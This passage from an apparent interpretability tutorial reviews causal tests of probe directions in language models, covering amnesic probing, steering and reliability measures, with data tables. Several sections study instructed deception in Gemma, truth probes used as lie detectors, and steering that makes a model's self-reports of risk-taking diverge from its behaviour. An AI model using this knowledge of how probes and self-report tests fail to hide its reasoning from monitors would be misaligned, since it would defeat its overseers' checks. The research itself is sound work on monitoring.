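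LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, on data like the data used to fit it. Two classes with the same average activation can still differ in spread, and an MLP block could respond to that difference. If the harmful requests in the data are also longer than the harmless ones, the edit removes the average difference in length from the activations too.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT needs the grammatical information that probes can decode from it. They removed each of six properties from the final-layer activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT was predicting, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

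| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
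| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that was easy to decode but that BERT evidently did not use at its final layer. Probes predicted them far better than always guessing the most common label would, yet removing them from that layer slightly improved word prediction. BERT may have used them earlier. When it was predicting hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from intermediate layers caused the largest losses at layers 5 to 7.

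Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance, because its rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy after removal was close to zero across the six properties. This comparison is confounded by the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738 and depends largely on how many labels a property has. The more directions were removed for a property, the more word accuracy fell, without exception. Subtracting the loss caused by random removal raises the rank correlation to about 0.6, but six properties are too few for either figure to settle whether probe accuracy and importance are related. The team warns against ranking the properties by importance, because it removed such different numbers of directions for each.

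The random control is informative only if the model still works after it. For grammatical relations, the real removal and the random control each removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 numbers. Removing that many destroys nearly everything, and the random control did almost as badly as the real removal. When BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases. The 12-tag version of parts of speech is much better evidence, because random removal lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, while the real removal lowered it by 32.

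As a further control, the researchers tested whether INLP had removed something else along with the property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed more than the label in the second case. Full recovery doesn't prove that the removal was precise, because retraining could compensate for other damage.

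The errors after removal are also consistent with a model that has lost information about parts of speech. In the sentences the team inspected, the model replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". When BERT guessed hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, a difference that an average over all words would have hidden.

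### Measuring how clean a removal is

Kumar and colleagues concluded from cases like these that probes are an unreliable basis for removing anything. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply that most of that evidence came from a different task, in which removal has to stop a model from relearning the property through further training. Interpreting an existing model only requires knowing whether it already uses the property. They propose measuring each edit with separate *validation probes*, trained on texts not used to design the edit.

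An edit is *complete* if it fully changes the target property. After a perfect removal, a validation probe should be maximally unsure, so for a property with $k$ possible values

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{uniform}}),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8, the distance from an even split is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. An edit is *selective* if it leaves other properties alone:

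$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{d(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m},$$

where the probabilities now come from a probe for some other property and $m$ is the largest change possible. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real and random labels, is a different quantity.) If a formality probe goes from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.9 = 0.78$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.53. It is zero for an edit that changes nothing, because completeness is then zero, or close to it.

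The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The target property was the subject's number (singular or plural), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". The researchers trained the validation probes on data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent, so that a probe for one could not succeed by reading the other.

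No method was reliable at every layer. Linear edits did better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Removal methods, including INLP, were far less reliable than edits that switch the property to its other value, such as from singular to plural. The definition of a complete edit may explain part of this gap, because a removal must bring the probe to exactly even odds, while a switch can overshoot and still count as complete. The finding is still a problem for alignment research, which usually tests necessity by removal.

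*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful edit may also do more damage to the rest of the representation, which makes it unclear whether the lost information or the damage changed the behaviour. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The paper's own method for switching a property reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than three older methods on every set of tests but one, where an older method was more selective. Because the score depends on the validation probes, an edit can score perfectly and still leave a trace that the model's later layers respond to.

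### When removal changes nothing

If removing the harm direction doesn't change how often a model refuses, the model may not use harm to decide whether to refuse. Researchers have to rule out at least three other explanations before they can conclude this.

The removal may be incomplete, as in the example where a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76 after the first projection. Researchers can check by training fresh probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations. If those probes still succeed, the null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

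Later layers may also restore what the edit removed, which interpretability researchers call *self-repair*. Elazar and colleagues saw this when they removed part-of-speech information (12 tags) from one of the first seven layers of BERT, with the word visible, and trained new probes on the layers above. The new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal from a later layer. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so some of this recovery may be nonlinear information that later layers turned back into linear form. Layer normalisation can also contribute, because it rescales the activation to a standard size, so deleting one term makes the remaining terms count for more. Researchers can check for repair by probing the layers after the edit, and they can apply the removal at every layer.

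The third possibility is that the model has a backup. Suppose two attention heads each add a refusal signal, and the model refuses if either signal is present. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so neither counts as necessary by this test, although the model uses both. The model stops refusing only when both are removed. A search that tests one component at a time will therefore miss any mechanism that has a backup. Testing pairs or larger groups helps, but the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all.

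Counting changed answers can also hide an effect of the removal. If a model scores "True" far above "False", a removal that halves the margin leaves the answer unchanged. Reporting the change in the margin alongside the number of changed answers avoids this problem.

A subtler failure comes from removing the wrong direction. Suppose the model refuses when the first coordinate of an activation, harm, is high. The second coordinate is length, which the model ignores when refusing. In the training data harmful requests are much longer, so the class averages are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$ and the mean difference points along

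$$u = \frac{(1, 3)}{\sqrt{10}} \approx (0.32, 0.95).$$

This direction detects harmful requests in the data very well. Adding about 6.3 units of it also steers the model to refuse, by raising the harm coordinate from $-1$ to $1$. This works because a large enough push along a mostly irrelevant direction also moves the part that controls the behaviour. But removing $u$ from a harmful request of ordinary length, at $(1, 0)$, gives $(0.9, -0.3)$. This keeps 90% of the harm coordinate, so the model still refuses. Directions for refusal or sycophancy can likewise pass tests of detection and steering, yet leave the behaviour intact when removed.

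Whether the projection fails depends on the prompts. On requests where length and harm go together as they did in training, it takes $(1, 3)$ to $(0, 0)$ and works on average. If the confound is also what varies most among requests of the same class, researchers can partly fix the problem by projecting out the direction of greatest within-class variation before computing the mean difference. In the example, this leaves only the harm coordinate. But if the model's own signal varies most, this step would remove that signal, so researchers still need a removal experiment to confirm the corrected direction.

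These ambiguities matter for a recent null result. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The persona raised the share of falsehoods believed in 1500 that the models called true from 3–6% to 41–89%. The truth probes' readings shifted the same way, as if the models had come to believe the falsehoods. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the rate from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in its effect would leave the rate at about 57%.

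A second probe, at the position where the answer appears, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. One would expect this if the probe reads a by-product of the decision, the third causal story described earlier. Ghosh concludes that the persona produces some other feature that determines the answer. The results were similar when the models wrote whole sentences and when a light form of fine-tuning was used.

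Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, which seems right. The experiment is strong evidence against the simple account in which a persona changes one linear truth signal and that signal determines the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models' judgements of truth play no part in the answer, because the result would be the same if a judgement were stored in nonlinear form or had a second copy along another direction. In either case, a probe used for lie detection can indicate that a model "believes" what it says when something other than the signal the probe reads produces the answer.

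### When removal changes something

A positive result can also mislead, because deleting part of an activation may simply damage the model. A damaged model could refuse less, answer at random or produce nonsense. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions, but that is not enough. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing a random direction often takes out less than removing a probe direction does. A fairer control removes the same share of the activation's size, and researchers should also check that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks.

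The edit may also remove information that is correlated with the target, as in Elazar and colleagues' experiment on grammatical relations. Researchers can use validation probes to detect this for any confound they think to test. They can also test the edit on prompts in which the target and the confound don't go together. For example, if the target is harm and the confound is length, removing information about harm should affect short and long harmful requests alike.

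Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the parts of one probe direction that affect behaviour from those that don't. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements deceptively, with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the direction of a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder expressed each activation as a sum of features, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is how active a feature is and $d_i$ is its direction. The probe's output is then approximately

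$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The team ranked the 16,384 features in two ways, by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and by how much a small change in $f_i$ affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Features high on both lists are called shared, and features high on only the first are called probe-only. The team removed a set of features by subtracting each $f_i d_i$ from the activation.

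Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Probe-only features changed 6% and random ones 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't broken it. A later comparison used sets of 16 features throughout and averaged over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's output, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
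| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe cut the activation's size by 13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared ones, but changed fewer answers. So the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. The random set is a much weaker control because only a few features are active on any one input, so removing 16 at random usually removes almost nothing.

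The top row qualifies the paper's title. Its features were chosen by both their alignment with the probe and their activity, and they changed more answers than any other set of that size. Choosing by alignment alone failed here for the same reason as in the search for toxicity neurons: a feature can point in the right direction but rarely be active. A probe can therefore help find features that influence the output, as long as activity is also a criterion in the search.

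Several details limit what the 27% shows. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the outcome they then measured. When they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The effect also depended on how many features they removed. It rose to 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the last ones influenced the outcome in the opposite direction.

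The edit also did not make the model honest. In a breakdown of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that removing the features takes away evidence for "True". Like setting a direction to zero, the edit pushes the output to one side as well as deleting information. They regard the consistent direction of the changes as a sign of causal control, but the model had called 710 of the 800 statements true before the edit, so far more answers could change to "False" than to "True". Because the model called nearly everything true, it is also a poor example of deception.

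Projecting out the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction has some influence on the output. Subtracting the shared features changed 12.1%, which the team interprets as two thirds of the direction's effect. That comparison is loose, because subtracting $f_i d_i$ removes all of a feature and not just the part along the probe. It would be stronger if the same statements changed their answers in both cases. The team studied one layer of one model, and excluded a logistic-regression probe because its most important features depended on the regularization penalty. The top-30 lists for no penalty and the heaviest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared features divided by all features on either list). A claim about which features that probe uses would therefore be meaningless without specifying the penalty.

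In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined the same division by tracing the computation that produces the activation. They replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B with *transcoders*, which reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of sparse features, so they could trace which earlier features contributed to a chosen number. Researchers usually trace the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a linear probe, so each prompt gave two graphs of contributing features. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both.

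| Concept (probe score before) | Only in the probe's graph | Only in the token's graph | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5) | −61.2 / 0% | −0.7 / 100% | −66.0 / 38% |
| Sentiment (28.3) | −40.4 / 0% | +0.4 / 100% | −27.7 / 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.4) | +5.1 / 0% | +0.5 / 92% | +10.2 / 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.9) | −12.0 / 25% | 0.0 / 100% | −38.9 / 67% |

Each cell gives the change in the probe's score and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed. The reasoning scores start below zero, so a rise in those scores means a weaker signal. For toxicity, removing about 190 features specific to the probe cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing about 350 features specific to the next token always changed that token but barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits.

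The first two columns largely confirm that the tracing method works, which is a narrower claim. The researchers used that method to group the features, according to whether it attributed the probe score or the token to them. The next token is also a poor measure of what a concept does. In one example, the model reads a toxic quotation in a report about harassment and continues with the word "removed". Recognizing the toxicity could affect the following sentence, or whether the model later refuses a request, without changing that word.

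The features suggest that the probes partly detected vocabulary. The toxicity data paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions on the same topic, which was meant to keep the probe from relying on keywords. But cleaning up a sentence replaces its offensive words, and the two most informative features, both in the first layer, responded to insults and slurs. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, which fits a dataset with many statements about cities. Lowering such a probe's score could mean that the model has lost information about place names rather than about truth.

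The last row is the most relevant to honesty research and shows the weakest separation. Removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed the next token on 25% of prompts. Removing the features in both graphs cut the probe's score by 93% and changed the token on 67% of prompts. In this model, much of what the truthfulness probe detects evidently comes from features that also help determine the next token. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed neither the score nor the token, because the probe was only 55% accurate and there was almost nothing to remove.

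## Pushing activations along a probe direction

Removing a direction $v$ tests whether a behaviour depends on it. Steering tests whether adding $\alpha v$ to the activations is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers have to choose which layers and tokens to steer, how large to make $\alpha$, and what to measure. Some read the text the model writes. Others compare the probabilities it gives to a few fixed answers, which reveals effects too small to change the text.

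The value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, activations had a length of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model, so a push that severely disrupts one model could have almost no effect on another. Researchers therefore often state the strength relative to the length of the activation, the standard deviation of activations along $v$, or the average gap between the two classes along $v$.

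### What a successful push shows

If a push along $v$ makes a model refuse harmless requests, the push is sufficient for refusal at that strength and on those prompts. This doesn't show that the model relies on $v$ when it refuses without the push. Suppose a model refuses whenever $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. Harmful requests produce the activation $(1, 0.01)$ and harmless ones produce $(-1, -0.01)$. A probe that reads only $h_2$ classifies every request correctly. Adding 2 to $h_2$ on a harmless request raises the sum from $-1.01$ to $0.99$, so the model refuses. But in ordinary refusals $h_2$ contributes only $0.01$ to a sum of $1.01$, and setting it to zero would change none of them.

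The push in this example is 100 times the natural gap of 0.02 between the classes, and a push the size of that gap would change nothing. Steering is therefore better evidence about how a model normally works when a push no larger than the gap succeeds, and when removing the direction also has an effect. Even then, $v$ may include a confound, as in the earlier example where steering with a harm probe also made the request less formal.

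Pushes near the end of the model need particular care. Each token has a vector in the model's output weights, and adding that vector to a late activation raises the token's score almost directly. Adding the vector for "Sorry" strongly enough will make almost any model begin its response with "Sorry", regardless of what normally causes it to refuse.

None of this matters to someone who only wants to control the model. A failed push is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have pushed too weakly or at the wrong layer.

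### Random pushes and side effects

A large push in any direction can change what a model does, simply because the resulting activation is unlike any that the model computes on real text. The standard control is a push of the same length in a random direction.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to test whether the direction that separates two languages in a model's activations also controls which language the model writes. Srivastav recorded activations for thousands of translated sentence pairs, computed the directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The same controls apply to this direction, although it is not a probe's weight vector. For the results below, Srivastav pushed activations at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B from English toward Chinese by five times the average gap between the languages.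 Each cell gives the share of Chinese characters in the output.

| Intended change | No push | Language direction | Random direction, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | almost 0 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The random pushes changed almost nothing, so the size of the push cannot explain the switch. In some larger Qwen models, however, random pushes also moved the output from Chinese towards English. These models may revert to English when disturbed, and without the random pushes as a control, researchers would have attributed the whole change to the language direction.

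Removing the direction gave a less clear result. Removing it at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B cut the share of Chinese from 0.890 to 0.176, but Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs the direction. Removing it in early and middle layers changed little, perhaps because later layers restored the signal or the model also carried it elsewhere. Pushing activations at layer 20 by just the average gap between Spanish and Chinese switched the output completely from Spanish to Chinese with little repetition, which is better evidence that the model responds to the direction at ordinary strengths.

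Pushing activations along a random direction is a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any given direction that the model responds to. A stricter control is to push along a direction with some other meaning, such as formality when the target is harm.

Researchers also need to check what else the push changes. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 school science questions while steering it from English to Chinese. A moderate push made it reason in Chinese on 98% of them, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, and accuracy among valid answers was 92.5%. A strong push produced Chinese every time, so it would have seemed better if Srivastav had measured only the output language, but it produced no valid answers.

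### Good detectors that steer badly

Early evidence suggested that researchers should not choose a steering direction by how well it detects a property, though they often do. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared probes trained on true and false statements. The mean difference classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, but it had a larger causal effect on the model's outputs. Their explanation is that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel other features, which is the difference between filters and patterns described earlier.

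In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts in two Gemma models. To test detection, they had each method separate texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. To test steering, they had a language model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. They chose each method's best steering strength on half the instructions and scored the method at that strength on the other half.

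| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. SAE features chosen by description are much worse than linear probes at detection but better at steering. Choosing the features by detection score instead raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered their steering score. The classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914 without using the model's activations, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of these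 concepts.

The low ranking of SAEs is in dispute. Wu and colleagues blame it partly on poor feature descriptions, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines. The strong result for prompting agrees with an earlier paper, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), which found that interventions on activations often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompts. In that paper, methods that interpret activations through the model's output tokens outperformed probes and SAEs on simple interventions.

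### Comparing directions at the same side effect

In comparisons like these, one direction may appear to steer better because it disturbs the model more. They also test only a few directions, so the best one for steering may lie somewhere in between. Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems. They measured the side effect of a push by how much it changes the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences:

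$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{push}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of sentences, $p_0$ and $p_{\text{push}}$ are the predictions without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers compared all directions at the same small value of $K$.

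Sadeghi and Becker took their directions from the family introduced earlier, which turns towards the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. $\lambda$ is naturally measured in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much a push raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift towards positive words.

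In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering was best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Used as a probe, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. The lowest score was for truthfulness in Gemma (0.596), barely better than guessing, yet pushing activations along that mean difference clearly changed the answers' likelihoods.

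Simple geometry explains most of this. If only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour, then a direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how many times as hard one can push along it for the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, the predicted effect is 42% of the mean difference's. Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, although they were too low for Gemma and for some sentiment results.

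The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer towards truth at all. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59.

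The sweep also shows that a probe's score can be a poor guide to where to intervene. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. Pushing along the mean difference had an effect of 0.333 at layer 14 but only 0.011 at layer 28, even though the side effect was nearly five times as large at layer 28.

Which direction steers best is much less certain. In the main experiment, the probe's input contained up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt had an extra instruction. The researchers therefore ran a second version with matching texts. Each cell below gives the steering effect relative to the mean difference, first with the original texts and then with matching ones.

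| Concept and model | Direction at $\lambda = \tau$ | Best direction, chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

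With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The large values for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because removing the instruction weakened the mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. In that one case, the direction at $\tau$, which is among the best probes, steered better than the mean difference, though directions at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ steered better still. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, but other directions sometimes work better.

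The method of pushing also affects the results. When the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, the best steering directions again lay closer to the mean difference in the four combinations they could compare. In the other two, rotation couldn't reach the chosen level of side effect. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction now beat the mean difference by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen, but the comparison favoured intermediate directions because rotating towards them acted more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral ones.

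Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and they kept less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, AUROC understates losses when it is near its ceiling, and the count drops to 9 of 12 on a scale that corrects for this. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

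### Detecting invented entities without refusing

The largest mismatch comes from questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2-2B made up an answer about 70% of the time, but that a linear probe separated invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 on. Part of this separation is easy, since the length of the name's input vector, before any processing, separated them with 83% accuracy. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents how familiar a name is.

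When the researchers pushed the activations towards "invented" along the mean difference between invented and real entities, the model refused less and made up more answers, though one might expect it to refuse more.

Galeone and colleagues explain the failure by showing that the refusal and detection directions are nearly perpendicular. They built the refusal direction from the model's output weights by averaging the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built the detection direction the same way, subtracting the average for confident openings ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1") from the average for cautious ones ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This"). The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models and was nearly the same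 in Gemma before and after instruction training.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. "I" is on the positive side of both lists, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors of different tokens were equally long and at right angles, these three shared tokens alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11.$$

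This estimate is rough because real token vectors are not at right angles. But it suggests that the cosine may largely reflect the choice of words, which would also help explain why it varies so little between models. The mean difference, which is computed from activations rather than chosen words, has a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, close to the magnitude of about 0.02 expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions.

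The refusal direction is also questionable. The paper equates it with the direction found by Arditi and colleagues, but they derived theirs from activations on harmful and harmless requests. The paper's direction is built from output tokens, so it represents the first word of a refusal. A signal about whether an entity exists could lead to that word through several more layers without pointing in this direction.

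A low cosine did not prevent steering. Pushing along the token-based detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. The researchers then rotated this direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible-sounding ones. It isn't clear that the rotation adds anything, though. They didn't report results for the unrotated direction on the same questions, and in a smaller test with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave 80% to 90% refusals.

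The paper uses output format as an example of one direction that can both detect a behaviour and change it. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the marker from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it in the last layers removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs did this. The task is about as favourable as possible, because the behaviour is a choice between two tokens and the direction is the difference between their output vectors.

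Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between detection and steering directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they built the format detector from activations, it was nearly at right angles to the steering direction, as it was for invented entities. The earlier apparent alignment came from using the same vector for detection and steering. They propose a functional test of whether the steering direction also works as a detector. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

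Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a similar behaviour. They pushed models towards "unknown" on factual questions, again along a mean difference. When a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, the push made it answer "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random push with the same side effect. When the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the rise was only 2 to 5 points.

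The labels may explain why the mean difference worked here and backfired in the other experiment. Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether the entity was real, which is a fact about the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker labelled them by whether the model answered correctly in any of six attempts. For 68% to 92% of the questions it never answered correctly, the model's main response was already to decline. Their mean difference therefore largely separated questions the model declined from questions it answered correctly, so it is less surprising that pushing activations along it made the model decline. The two experiments also used different models and questions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

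### When related concepts come apart

Steering can also test whether two related concepts are the same inside a model. Harmfulness and refusal are an obvious pair to test, since a probe can still detect harm in a model whose refusals have weakened. A researcher could push along each direction and measure whether the model refuses and whether, when asked, it calls the request harmful. If a push causes refusals without changing its answer about harm, the direction controls the response and not the perception of harm.

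In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare what four models report about their appetite for risk with how much risk they take. They measured self-reports with two psychological questionnaires and behaviour with two games, in which the player earns rising rewards by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon but can lose them by going too far. They ran the questionnaires and games separately, applying the same push at the same strength in both. They counted an effect only if it differed from the average effect of random pushes, in the intended direction, by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random pushes' effects.

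| Source of the direction | Self-report changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

A model that describes itself as bolder after a push may therefore play exactly as before. Even at eight times the usual strength, pushes along directions from personality descriptions left behaviour within the range of the random controls. One of the two methods based on the model's own choices was a logistic probe, so a probe's weight vector can steer behaviour well if the probe's labels record that behaviour.

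The instructions seem to affect both self-report and behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from simpler cues. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for features such as large quantities and answer format from the steering vectors, the vectors based on instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while those based on the model's own choices kept 74%.

Even the directions based on choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other game, so they are not general directions for risk-taking. This may be because the researchers built them by comparing game positions where the model would turn over many cards with positions where it would turn over few. Those positions may also differ in their odds, so pushing along these directions might make the model treat a position as safer without making it more willing to take risks.

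The researchers also combined one direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report. When both pointed towards more risk or both towards less, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When the self-report direction was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A push could make a model take more risks while its self-reports indicated more caution, which is a problem for any safety test that relies on asking a model how it would behave.

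## Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping, or patching, replaces an activation with one the model computed on another input, whereas removal and steering put the model in a state that a researcher has constructed. With well-chosen inputs, swapping can also show how later layers use the information they receive.

### One pair of prompts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like these:

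- Donor: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
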